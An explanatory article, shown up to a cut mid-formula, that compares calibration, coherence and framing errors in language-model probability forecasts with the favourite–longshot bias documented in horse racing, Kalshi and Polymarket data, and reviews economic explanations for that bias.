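# Biases in language model probability forecasts compared with biases in betting markets

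## How prices and model answers are read and tested as probabilities

Betting markets and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, both supply figures for how likely an event is. In a market, people stake money on outcomes, and anyone can convert the going price into a percentage. A language model writes its figure as text, or researchers compute one from numbers inside the model. Both kinds of figure contain systematic errors. In betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) tend to be overpriced, so they return less on average than bets on likely outcomes (favourites). Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. Language models may give forecasts that are too close to 50%, assign probabilities to a complete list of outcomes that do not add up to 100%, or change their answer when only the wording changes. Judging whether the market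 and model errors have anything in common first requires knowing what each number means and how to show that it is wrong.

### Prices, odds and pools

The simplest case is the yes/no contract traded on prediction markets such as Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. The contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A buyer who pays 62 cents breaks even on average only if the event happens 62% of the time, so 62% is the contract's implied probability. US presidential contracts traded near that price on election evening in 2024. Le (2026) points out in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that this reading is sound only if contracts priced at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time. The price also need not equal the traders' average belief, a result Le credits to the economist Charles Manski.

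Bookmakers quote odds instead. Decimal odds of 4.00 mean that a winning one-dollar bet returns four dollars, stake included, so the bet breaks even at a probability of 1/4. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.25 on the favourite in a tennis match and 4.00 on the longshot. The implied probabilities are 80% and 25%, which add up to 105%. The 5 points above 100% are the bookmaker's margin, called the overround. Someone who stakes 80 dollars on the favourite and 25 on the longshot pays 105 dollars and collects 100 whoever wins. Analysts often remove the overround by dividing each probability by the total, which here gives 76.2% and 23.8%. This assumes the bookmaker spread the margin in proportion to the implied probabilities. If the bookmaker put more of it on the longshot, 23.8% is still too high.

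In a parimutuel pool, the usual system at racetracks, all bets go into one pot instead of being placed at quoted prices. The operator takes a cut, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a pot of 10,000 dollars has 800 on one horse and the cut is 15%. If that horse wins, each dollar bet on it returns 8,500/800, or about 10.63 dollars. The horse's implied probability is its share of the pot, 8%, and the shares of all the horses add up to 100%. But a bettor needs the horse to win 9.4% of the time to break even, and the break-even figures for the whole field add up to about 118%. Bettors learn the final payout only when betting closes.

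### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore obtain a forecast in several ways. The method they choose, the prompt and the answer format together are called the elicitation.

Most developers ask the model for a number. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs test bots on a standard prompt that contains the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news. The prompt asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and it requires a percentage as the last line. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires a number between 0 and 1 in every case and tells the model to fall back on the base rate (how often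 such events happen). *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence in their own answers lay mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly on multiples of 5. Those models are old, and confidence in an answer is not a forecast, but similar rounding would distort forecasts of longshots most, because a model that writes only multiples of 5 cannot give a probability between 0% and 5%.

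Researchers can also use a model's token probabilities instead of the number it writes. For a yes/no question, they take the probabilities of the two answer tokens and rescale them to sum to one. For numerical answers, some models split "23" into the tokens "2" and "3". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) therefore multiplies the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" given "2", and counts "2" alone as an answer only if the text ends there. The result is the probability that the model writes 23, which is easy to confuse with the probability of the event being forecast.

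The way a model is asked for a probability can substantially change its answer. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) built small artificial worlds in which they could calculate every probability exactly. For an event with an exact probability of 0.694, Jev, a commercial decision service, returned 0.84 through a yes/no interface and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, a user who trusts 0.84 should decline and a user who trusts 0.97 should answer yes. Chen and Li picked that example after seeing the results, but across 1,000 worlds the two interfaces led to different actions in 32.8% of usable pairs.

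Answers also vary from run to run unless the developer turns off the random choice of tokens. Metaculus's bots therefore forecast five times and submit an aggregate. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater and reports that single runs are unstable because a run may miss a key fact or rely on a wrong base rate. The plain mean of many runs was hard to beat. A model that read all the runs and chose one figure gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the mean.

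The full system built by Alur and colleagues uses several agents, each a model that chooses its own news searches and uses each result to decide on the next. The agents work independently, and each produces a probability. A supervisor model then looks for points where they disagree, runs further searches and produces one figure. Finally, a statistical correction pushes that figure away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that the models' probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. A forecast published by such a system already includes a correction, so its errors differ from those of the model alone.

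### Calibration, coherence and framing sensitivity

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Testing this requires many events with known outcomes. Calibration also does not measure how much a forecaster knows. In Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes, so a program that answered 33% every time would have been calibrated but useless for telling which events were more likely.

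Coherence is agreement of a set of probabilities with the rules of probability, and checking it requires nothing but the answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who puts 0.5 on Trump becoming US president and 0.7 on someone else doing so. Their checks include these:

- an event and its negation must add up to 1;
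- two equivalent statements must get the same probability;
- an event cannot be more likely than something it implies.

More generally, the probabilities over any partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, have to total 100%.

Incoherence costs money if the forecaster is willing to bet. Someone who gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning should accept 60 cents as a fair price for a contract that pays one dollar if that party wins. A trader can sell that person both contracts for 1.20 dollars and will pay out at most one dollar. A set of bets that are each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. The arithmetic is the same as for a bookmaker's overround, but a bookmaker earns money from a total of 105% because he only sells at the quoted odds, while a forecaster who would also buy at the stated figures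 loses money. Paleka and colleagues allow for some noise between runs by setting their threshold for a violation at the equivalent of 110% for the two parties together.

Framing sensitivity is a change in the stated probability when the wording changes but the event does not. Testing for it requires two wordings with a known logical relation, because a model may reasonably answer two loose paraphrases differently (*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, 2026). The test also needs a control for randomness. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the same probabilities framed as gains and as losses, and the category of advice changed in 34.2% of cases. Repeating one wording unchanged produced disagreement in 7.1% of cases, which leaves roughly 27 percentage points attributable to framing. When the prompt stated the chances of both the good and the bad outcome, the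 rate of change fell to 6.7%, about the same as for the repeats. The experiment measured advice, but the same design can test forecasts.

A forecaster can pass one of these tests and fail another. The 33% program is calibrated on Metaculus questions, but it also gives 33% to each question's negation, so the two answers add up to 66% instead of 100%. Conversely, someone who always gives the favourite 90% and the opponent 10%, when favourites win only 70% of matches, is coherent but badly calibrated. Chen and Li found a real case in Kev, a small model with an added component that assigns probabilities to options. Kev came closer than Jev to the exact probabilities when asked about the full list of categories. But when asked separately about an event and its opposite, Kev gave answers whose sum was off from 100% by 51 points on average, compared with 9 for Jev. Chen and Li could not establish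 why.

### Scores, slopes and returns

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (s − y)², where s is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. If events stated at s happen with frequency q, the expected score is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = q(1 − q) + (s − q)².

The term q(1 − q) remains even when the stated probability is exactly right. The term (s − q)² is the penalty for miscalibration.

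To describe the shape of a miscalibration, researchers work in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), for which they also write logit(p). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6, so the extremes are stretched out. The calibration line is

logit(frequency) = a + b · logit(stated).

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. When a = 0, a slope b above 1 means compression, where the stated probabilities are too close to 50%, so unlikely events happen less often than stated and likely ones more often. A slope below 1 means overconfidence, where the stated probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. Le fits this line to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. In one case, the slope is 1.83 for political contracts about a week before they settle, and a price of 70 cents corresponds to a frequency of about 83%.

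Suppose events given a 10% probability happen 5% of the time. If a = 0, the slope is 1.34, and the line then determines how often events happen at every other price. The returns below are for a buyer who pays the stated probability in cents, before fees.

| Stated probability or price | Actual frequency | Added to expected Brier score | Average return to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.0025 | −50% |
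| 30% | 24.3% | 0.0032 | −19% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 75.7% | 0.0032 | +8% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 0.0025 | +6% |

In a market with favourite–longshot bias, buyers of longshots lose and buyers of favourites gain. Such a market and a compressed forecast therefore have the same calibration curve, even if the causes differ.

The two right-hand columns measure the error in different ways. The Brier penalty depends on the gap in percentage points, so it is the same at 10% and at 90%. The return depends on the gap relative to the price, and 5 cents is half of a 10-cent stake but only an eighteenth of a 90-cent one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the lead of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, over the best models of late 2025 at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The longshot error's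 penalty of 0.0025 is about a seventh of that lead, even if every question is a longshot of this kind. A model could therefore rank near the top on accuracy and still lead someone who relied on it to buy low-priced contracts into heavy losses.

Logarithmic scores are more sensitive to this error. Metaculus compares two teams by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, then multiplying by 100. On events that happen 5% of the time, a team that forecasts 10% loses, on average, about 1.7 points per question to a team that forecasts 5%.

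A negative intercept a can make longshots too expensive without any compression. A line with b = 1 and a = −0.75 also turns 10% into 5%, but it turns 90% into 81%, so every Yes contract is too expensive, including favourites. The two cases look the same in data on longshots alone, so Le reads the slope as compression only where the intercept is close to zero.

### AI forecasters against people in 2026

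Most current comparisons come from two test beds. One, ForecastBench, is run by the Forecasting Research Institute and asks about events that have not yet happened, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers cannot have leaked into a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates others from databases of economic, conflict and similar statistics. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that accuracy is equal. The comparison also relies on extrapolation, because the institute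 last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms are not clearly distinct from its database questions. For example, climate records can settle whether July 2026 was the warmest July on record. *Not So Fast* also cites the institute's own earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. This copying matters more than the ranking for the study of bias, because a model that repeats a market price also repeats any longshot bias in it.

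Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters. This difference is no evidence that either team was better (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points.

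The leading entries are mostly specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind them. Even systems this accurate can make elementary mistakes. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that forecasting agents still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly.

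## Evidence that betting markets overprice unlikely outcomes

### Racetracks

The longest record of this bias comes from horse racing. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) traces the first report to Griffith's 1949 article in the *American Journal of Psychology*. Snowberg and Wolfers plotted Griffith's returns beside those of later studies and found that bets at longer odds had worse returns, a pattern that had been stable for half a century.

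Their own data cover all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001, about ten times as many as any earlier study had used. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, picking horses at random lost 23%, and backing only horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost 61%. The loss did not grow perfectly steadily as the odds lengthened. Between 4/1 and 9/1, for example, it stayed at about 18%.

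All these bets lose on average because the track takes a cut of the pool. But if bettors spread their money in line with the horses' true chances, favourites and longshots would lose the same percentage. The bias is the difference between the 5.5% loss on favourites and the 61% loss on longshots. At odds of exactly 100/1, a winning dollar returns 101 dollars, so the bettor breaks even if the horse wins once in 101 starts. A 61% loss at those odds means that the horse wins about once in 260 starts.

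The pattern appears under different ways of setting odds. Snowberg and Wolfers found it equally clear in 380,000 starts in Britain, where bookmakers quote the odds, and in 2.7 million starts in Australia, where bookmakers compete with a state-run pool. They list two exceptions, a study by Busche and Hall and another by Busche alone, which together cover about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan. Several small studies had reported that bettors neglect favourites even more in the last race of the day, when most of them are trying to win back losses. In Snowberg and Wolfers' larger sample of 6.4 million starts, the last race did not differ significantly from the others.

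### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Prediction markets charge bettors much less than racetracks do, and early research found mixed evidence that they overprice longshots. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites one study that found no favourite–longshot bias in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange. Another found overpriced longshots on the InTrade exchange, but only in contracts with well over ten days left to run.

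Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. For each contract, they recorded the last price before closing and, where available, the prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. They counted both sides of every trade, since someone who buys Yes at 5 cents is trading with someone who buys No at 95 cents. This gave 313,972 prices, two-thirds of which were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

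People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. The losses shrank as the price rose, and above 50 cents the average return was slightly positive. Above 70 cents, the gains were small but statistically significant even after fees.

Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time, so its buyers lose 40% on average before fees. The opposing No contract costs 95 cents, wins 97% of the time and earns 2.1% on average. This difference explains why the average return on a Kalshi contract in the study was −20% before fees, even though trading only moves money between traders. The average gives a 5-cent contract as much weight as a 95-cent contract, and the mean of −40% and +2.1% is about −19%.

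The average gap between price and outcome shrank every day as closing approached, with a steep drop on the last day, but the bias persisted. Bürgi and colleagues measured the bias by fitting a straight line relating a Yes contract's profit to its price. A slope of zero means no bias, and a positive slope means that expensive contracts do better than cheap ones. The slope was 0.038 ten days before closing and 0.036 on the closing day, and it was significantly positive on every day between. The bias was also present in heavily traded contracts, with a slope of 0.032 in the fifth of contracts with the most trading and 0.045 in the fifth with the least. The bias may be fading, as the slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025.

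Every Kalshi trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31.46% on average and makers 9.64%, again weighting all contracts equally regardless of price. Only takers paid fees in this period, but the fee was at most about 7% of the price, too little to explain a difference of 22 percentage points. Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less, and their losses rose more steeply than makers' as prices fell. But makers also lost money on contracts at 10 cents or less, while they earned 2.6% on those at 50 cents or more. So impatient buyers' willingness to pay extra for a quick trade does not fully explain the bias.

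### How one Polymarket dataset gives losses and gains

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), the largest study so far, found a more complicated pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. It defined longshots as purchases below 10 cents and favourites as purchases at 90 cents or more. It calculated returns before fees, as if buyers had held each contract until it settled.

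Polymarket groups related contracts under headings that it calls events. The event "Presidential Election Winner 2024", for instance, contained one contract on Donald Trump, one on Kamala Harris and others on further candidates. Half of all events have a single contract, but the largest has 144. An analyst can therefore average over contracts, over events or over all the money spent. The results differ even in sign:

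| How purchases are averaged | Longshot return | 95% interval | Longshot win rate minus price | Favourite return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract counts equally | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 points | +0.28% |
| All purchases pooled | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | −0.23 points | +0.83% |
| Each event counts equally | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.20 points | +0.39% |

An invented example shows how the average return on longshots can change sign when the same purchases are weighted differently. Suppose half of all events have one contract each, and longshots in them return +20% on average. The other half have four contracts each, and longshots in them return −15%. Averaged over contracts, the return is (20 − 4 × 15)/5 = −8%, because four-fifths of the contracts are in the four-contract events. Averaged over events, it is (20 − 15)/2 = +2.5%. If buyers put 90% of their longshot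 money into the four-contract events, the return on all the money is −11.5%.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe changed the weights in their data one step at a time:

1. With every contract weighted equally, longshots returned −6.30%.
2. Giving every event the same total weight, divided equally among its contracts, raised the return to +4.03%. Contracts in events with many listings had therefore done worse than the rest.
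3. Weighting the contracts within each event by the money spent on them hardly mattered, and the return became +4.09%.
4. Weighting the events by the money spent on longshots in each one lowered the return to −19.35%. Buyers had spent most in events where longshots did badly.

The number of contracts in an event and the amount spent on it affect returns separately, and neither effect follows a simple pattern. For example, returns do not fall steadily as events get larger.

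The pooled loss of 19% on longshots is the least certain of these figures. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%, so the data do not rule out that pooled longshot purchases were fairly priced. A contract bought for 1 cent pays 100 times its price if it wins, so a few such wins in events that attracted a lot of money would change the total considerably. The gain on favourites is much smaller but better established, since its interval is above zero under all three methods.

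The appropriate average depends on the question. The pooled figure describes the overall result for the money staked. Weighting contracts equally comes closer to showing how far a reader can trust the price of a typical contract. Weighting events equally stops one election with 30 candidates from counting 30 times, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the event-weighted average as a secondary measure because Polymarket's events are not all alike. Some list alternative answers to one question, while others collect related questions that can all resolve Yes.

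### From a quarter of a point to a 19% loss

In the pooled figures, longshots won only 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, but buyers lost 19.35% of their stake. Together, these figures imply an average price of just under 1.2 cents. At that price, 1,000 contracts cost about $11.90. On average, about 9.6 of them win and pay a dollar each, so the buyer loses about $2.30, or 19%. The same error on a 50-cent contract would cost the buyer less than half a percent. An error of this size would add only about 0.000005 to the expected Brier score.

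Longshots accounted for 1.2% of the money in the study, about $274 million, so their 19% loss amounts to about $53 million. Favourites accounted for 43%, and their 0.83% gain amounts to about $80 million.

When every contract counts equally, the average return and the average probability error have opposite signs. Longshots lost 6.30% on average, yet they won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This can happen because a return divides the error by the price. Suppose one group of contracts costs 1 cent and wins 0.5% of the time, while an equally large group costs 8 cents and wins 9% of the time. The errors are −0.5 and +1 point, which average +0.25. The returns are −50% and +12.5%, which average about −19%. Researchers usually test AI forecasts by counting each question once and measuring errors in percentage points. Someone who tested Polymarket prices this way would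 conclude that contracts below 10 cents were slightly underpriced.

That conclusion would not extend to somewhat more likely outcomes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also measured returns across the whole price range, again giving each contract equal weight. Buyers lost money at most prices below 50 cents and made money at most prices above it. Losses were largest at about 20 to 25 cents and gains at about 60 cents, and the errors in percentage points followed broadly the same pattern. Polymarket therefore overprices unlikely outcomes, but most of the error in percentage points is at prices above 10 cents, the study's cutoff for a longshot.

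As on Kalshi, takers, who accept a posted offer, did worse than makers, who post one. When contracts were weighted equally, takers who bought longshots lost 31.17% and makers who bought them lost 3.50%. When purchases were pooled, the losses were much closer, at 22.17% and 17.56%. The pooled loss on longshots was largest, at 28.72%, in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading, so thin trading does not explain it.

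A few habitual gamblers don't explain the losses on longshots either. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots made 26.6% of the following month's longshot purchases by value. They lost 21.96%, about the same as the 20.33% lost by everyone else.

Overpricing can also go undetected when longshot prices are compared only with the next day's prices. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed one set of longshot purchases, all made through posted offers, until the contracts settled. A day after purchase, the contracts were trading 6.6% higher on average than the buyers had paid, but at settlement the purchases had lost 36%.

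### Sports and other exceptions

The bias is clearest in Polymarket's cryptocurrency and political contracts. Longshots in cryptocurrency lost 14.84% with contracts weighted equally and 12.63% with purchases pooled. In politics they lost 16.34% and 46.15%, and all four intervals exclude zero. Longshots in sports gained 2.43% and 18.11%, but both intervals include zero, so the sports results don't show the usual bias or give firm evidence of the opposite one. Sports make up more than half of the settled contracts, so they pull the platform's equally weighted average towards zero.

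Results for other categories depend heavily on the method. Finance longshots lost 72.40% when purchases were pooled but only 2.62% when contracts were weighted equally. Weather longshots lost 25.15% when contracts were weighted equally but gained 24.74% when weighted by money spent.

In some sports markets, the bias is reversed, and bets on longshots return more than bets on favourites. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) cites earlier studies that found this reverse bias in bets on the winners of major-league baseball and ice hockey games, and in some American point-spread markets, where the bet is on the margin of victory. These findings and those from Hong Kong show that betting markets often, but not always, overprice longshots.

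Moshrefi's own data cover 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games, made between March and May 2026. In the middle of a contract's life, which includes most of the game, prices matched win rates almost exactly. In the last ten minutes before the market closed, the log-odds slope was 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for ice hockey. Ice hockey teams priced at 10 to 40 cents in those minutes almost never won. A slope above 1 means that longshots were too expensive, although Moshrefi describes the result as the reverse of the usual tendency to overrate small chances. The confusion arises because Moshrefi fits win rates as a function of prices, while psychologists fit perceived chances as a function of true ones, and swapping the axes reverses the curve's shape.

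Part of this late distortion may come from sorting trades by how long before the market's close they were made. The market closes when the game ends, and a trailing team that ties the score late usually sends the game into overtime. A trade made just before the equaliser then falls outside the last ten minutes of trading. The trades in those ten minutes therefore come disproportionately from games without a comeback, which would make trailing teams look overpriced even if traders had judged their chances correctly.

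Moshrefi also found that parlays, single contracts that pay only if several teams all win, were overpriced. They cost more than the product of the prices for each team to win, and the excess grew with the number of teams. This was true even for parlays built from games whose individual prices were well calibrated.

### Changes as settlement approaches

How the bias changes as settlement approaches depends on the subject. Le analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and separated Kalshi's miscalibration into components, including a time effect common to all subjects, a bias specific to each subject, and an interaction between the two. A correction fitted to political contracts a week before settlement may therefore be wrong for sports contracts, or for the same political contracts a day before settlement.

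Temperature markets are an especially clear case because the error moves from one end of the price range to the other. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Each event divides the possible temperatures into ranges, usually between 7 and 11, and exactly one wins. About 48 hours before the daily peak, contracts at 10 cents or less were overpriced by roughly 0.9 percentage points. The error faded as weather information arrived, and between 9 and 3 hours before the peak these contracts were slightly underpriced.

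In the last 12 hours, favourites priced between 75 and 95 cents were too expensive, by about 10 points at the six-hour mark. This overconfidence is the opposite of the compression found in Kalshi's political prices.

Qiu and Qiu then tested whether betting against each error would have made money in July 2026, using rules fixed on earlier data. Buying No on the overpriced favourites returned 51% after fees, but this came from only 184 trades, with an interval from about 2% to 103%. Buying No on the overpriced longshots lost 0.2%. The calculation also leaves out trading costs other than fees, so a trader could not have counted on either return.

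### Good calibration across a million questions

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a much more favourable assessment of prediction markets in *PNAS*. They compared 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold with the outcomes. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subject areas, and looked from a few hours to several years ahead. Their preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were highly calibrated overall, even early on, when information was scarce. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

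This result is compatible with heavy losses on longshots. The gap between a price of 1.2 cents and a win rate of 0.96% is too small to see on a chart running from 0% to 100%, and even Kalshi's gap of a few percentage points for low-priced contracts looks minor. Bürgi and colleagues call Kalshi's prices pretty good predictors of outcomes. The million observations also count contracts and questions rather than dollars. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted contracts equally, the average errors at both ends of Polymarket's price range were only about a quarter of a percentage point.

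Forecasts can also look well calibrated overall when errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the study's published summary, which mentions "systematic tendencies toward over- or underestimation in highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events connected with elections.

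These are errors in the average level of the forecasts, and a shifted intercept can produce them without any favourite–longshot bias. If most questions about conflict concern unlikely events, a general overestimate of conflict will look like overpriced longshots in the data. The underestimation of election events is also consistent with the large losses on Polymarket's political longshots, because the average over all election contracts includes many at middling and high prices, where underpricing can outweigh the overpricing of the cheapest contracts.

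## Why betting markets misprice longshots

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias*, list seven explanations that economists and psychologists have proposed since 1949. Each implies that longshots cost too much, so researchers cannot tell which is right from the overall pattern of returns. They have to compare predictions on which the explanations differ, such as the prices of combined bets, the effect of more bettors, or whether the bias persists without fees.

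### Love of risk and misjudged chances

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1965 that bettors know the horses' true chances but enjoy risk, so they accept a lower average return for a small chance of a large win. Other economists have suggested that bettors value the bragging rights from picking a 50/1 winner, the thrill of holding the ticket, or rare large wins in particular. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that these variants have the same effect on prices.

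Griffith, who first reported the bias, thought instead that bettors overestimate small chances. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later made a similar idea part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. In this account, people act as if an event with probability p had a different probability, w(p), which is above p for unlikely events and below it for likely ones. This is called probability weighting. A common formula, from the economist Drazen Prelec, is

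w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a).

Probabilities are undistorted when a = 1 and more distorted as a gets smaller. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a = 0.928 closely fits the returns at American racetracks. A bettor with this value treats a 1% chance as 1.6%, a 5% chance as 6.3% and a 90% chance as 88.3%. The bettor may know that a chance is 1% and still give it more weight in a decision, so the distortion need not come from a false belief.

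Win bets alone cannot show whether bettors overbet longshots because they love risk or because they overweight small probabilities. Suppose a horse at 100/1 wins once in 260 starts, and ignore the track's cut. If bettors know this chance, the odds imply that they value the 101-dollar payout, which includes their stake, 260 times as much as the one dollar they bet. If they value the payout at only 101 times the stake, the odds imply that they treat the chance as 1 in 101. Both explanations can fit the data at any odds. Snowberg and Wolfers cite two earlier studies that tried to separate them using only win bets and reached opposite conclusions.

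### The test with exotic bets

Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to exotic bets, which involve several horses. In an exacta, the bettor picks the first two horses in order; in a quinella, the first two in either order; and in a trifecta, the first three in order.

If bettors love risk, only the overall chance and payout of a bet matter. An exacta (a bet that horse A wins and horse B comes second) with a 1% chance should then have the same odds as a horse with a 1% chance of winning, and be just as overpriced. Snowberg and Wolfers assume that if bettors instead misjudge probabilities, they first judge the chance that A wins, then the chance that B comes second if A wins. Each event may be only moderately unlikely, so bettors misjudge its chance only slightly. The exacta's payout is the product of the payouts for the two steps.

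For example, suppose A is at 4/1 and B at 9/1, so their implied probabilities are 20% and 10%. If A wins, B has 10 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or a 12.5% chance of coming second. A winning $1 bet returns $5 on A and $8 at a 12.5% chance. The exacta with A first should therefore return 5 × 8 = $40, or odds of 39/1. The same calculation with B first gives 44/1. The average odds in the data for such pairs were 39/1 and 44/1.

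Across all the recorded bets, misperception predicted prices better than love of risk did:

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error if bettors love risk | Average error if they misjudge chances | Bets for which misperception came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The errors are percentages of the actual price. They are large even for the better theory, and Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that neither theory explains the prices of exotic bets on longshots well.

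Snowberg and Wolfers also tested the theories using exacta and quinella prices together. For 60,288 pairs of horses that finished first and second, they calculated the probability under each theory that the more favoured horse had come first. The misperception forecasts were positively correlated with the results. The love-of-risk forecasts were negatively correlated because, under that theory, much of an exacta's high price reflects the pleasure of risk, which makes the estimated chance of winning too low. The data record payouts only for winning combinations, so the estimate was too low for whichever order had actually occurred.

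The tests rely on assumptions about how bettors think. The calculation of the chance of coming second in the example assumes that B's prospects against the other horses don't depend on A having won. This assumption can fail, for instance when a favourite loses because of an injury that also made it unlikely to finish second. Snowberg and Wolfers repeated the comparison using chances of second place estimated from the data, and misperception still did better on all three bets.

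The two-step assumption is more important. If bettors judged the exacta as a single unlikely event and overweighted that chance, its price would be the same as under love of risk. The test therefore rejects both love of risk and one-step misperception, and supports only step-by-step misperception. Laboratory experiments support this assumption, but the Kalshi parlays that Moshrefi studied fit it less well. If bettors judged step by step, a parlay would cost the product of its component prices. These parlays cost more, although a seller's margin could explain the difference.

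### Disagreement among traders

A market can overprice longshots even if traders are right on average and indifferent to risk. Mukhtar Ali showed this for two-horse races in 1977, and Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) derived the same result for yes/no contracts. Manski assumes that traders maximise their expected winnings, that each spends a fixed budget in full, and that budgets are unrelated to beliefs.

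Let P be the price of a Yes contract in dollars and S the share of traders who think the event more likely than P. These traders spend everything on Yes, and each dollar buys 1/P contracts. The others buy No at a price of 1 − P. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so

S/P = (1 − S)/(1 − P), which gives S = P.

The price therefore equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 20%. The mean belief is 10%, but at 10 cents half the traders would buy Yes and get ten contracts per dollar, while the other half would buy No at 90 cents and get only 1.1. The price of Yes has to rise until traders want equal numbers of Yes and No contracts. The share of traders with beliefs above P is (0.20 − P)/0.20, and setting this equal to P gives P = 1/6, or 16.7 cents. With 600 traders who have a dollar each, 100 then buy 600 Yes contracts and 500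 buy 600 No contracts. If the event really has a 10% chance, the Yes buyers lose 40% on average.

Whether this produces a favourite–longshot bias depends on how traders' beliefs relate to the true probability. Under Manski's condition, when the price is below 50 cents, most traders think the event is less likely than the price implies. Longshots are therefore overpriced if the median trader is right, as Ali assumed. Manski also shows that the price alone only places the mean belief between P² and 2P − P², where P is the price. For a price of 16.7 cents, that range is 2.8% to 30.6%.

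Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people would stake everything on a small difference of opinion. They considered traders with logarithmic utility, who value each additional dollar less as they become richer. A trader with wealth y and belief q then wants

y(q − P)/(P(1 − P))

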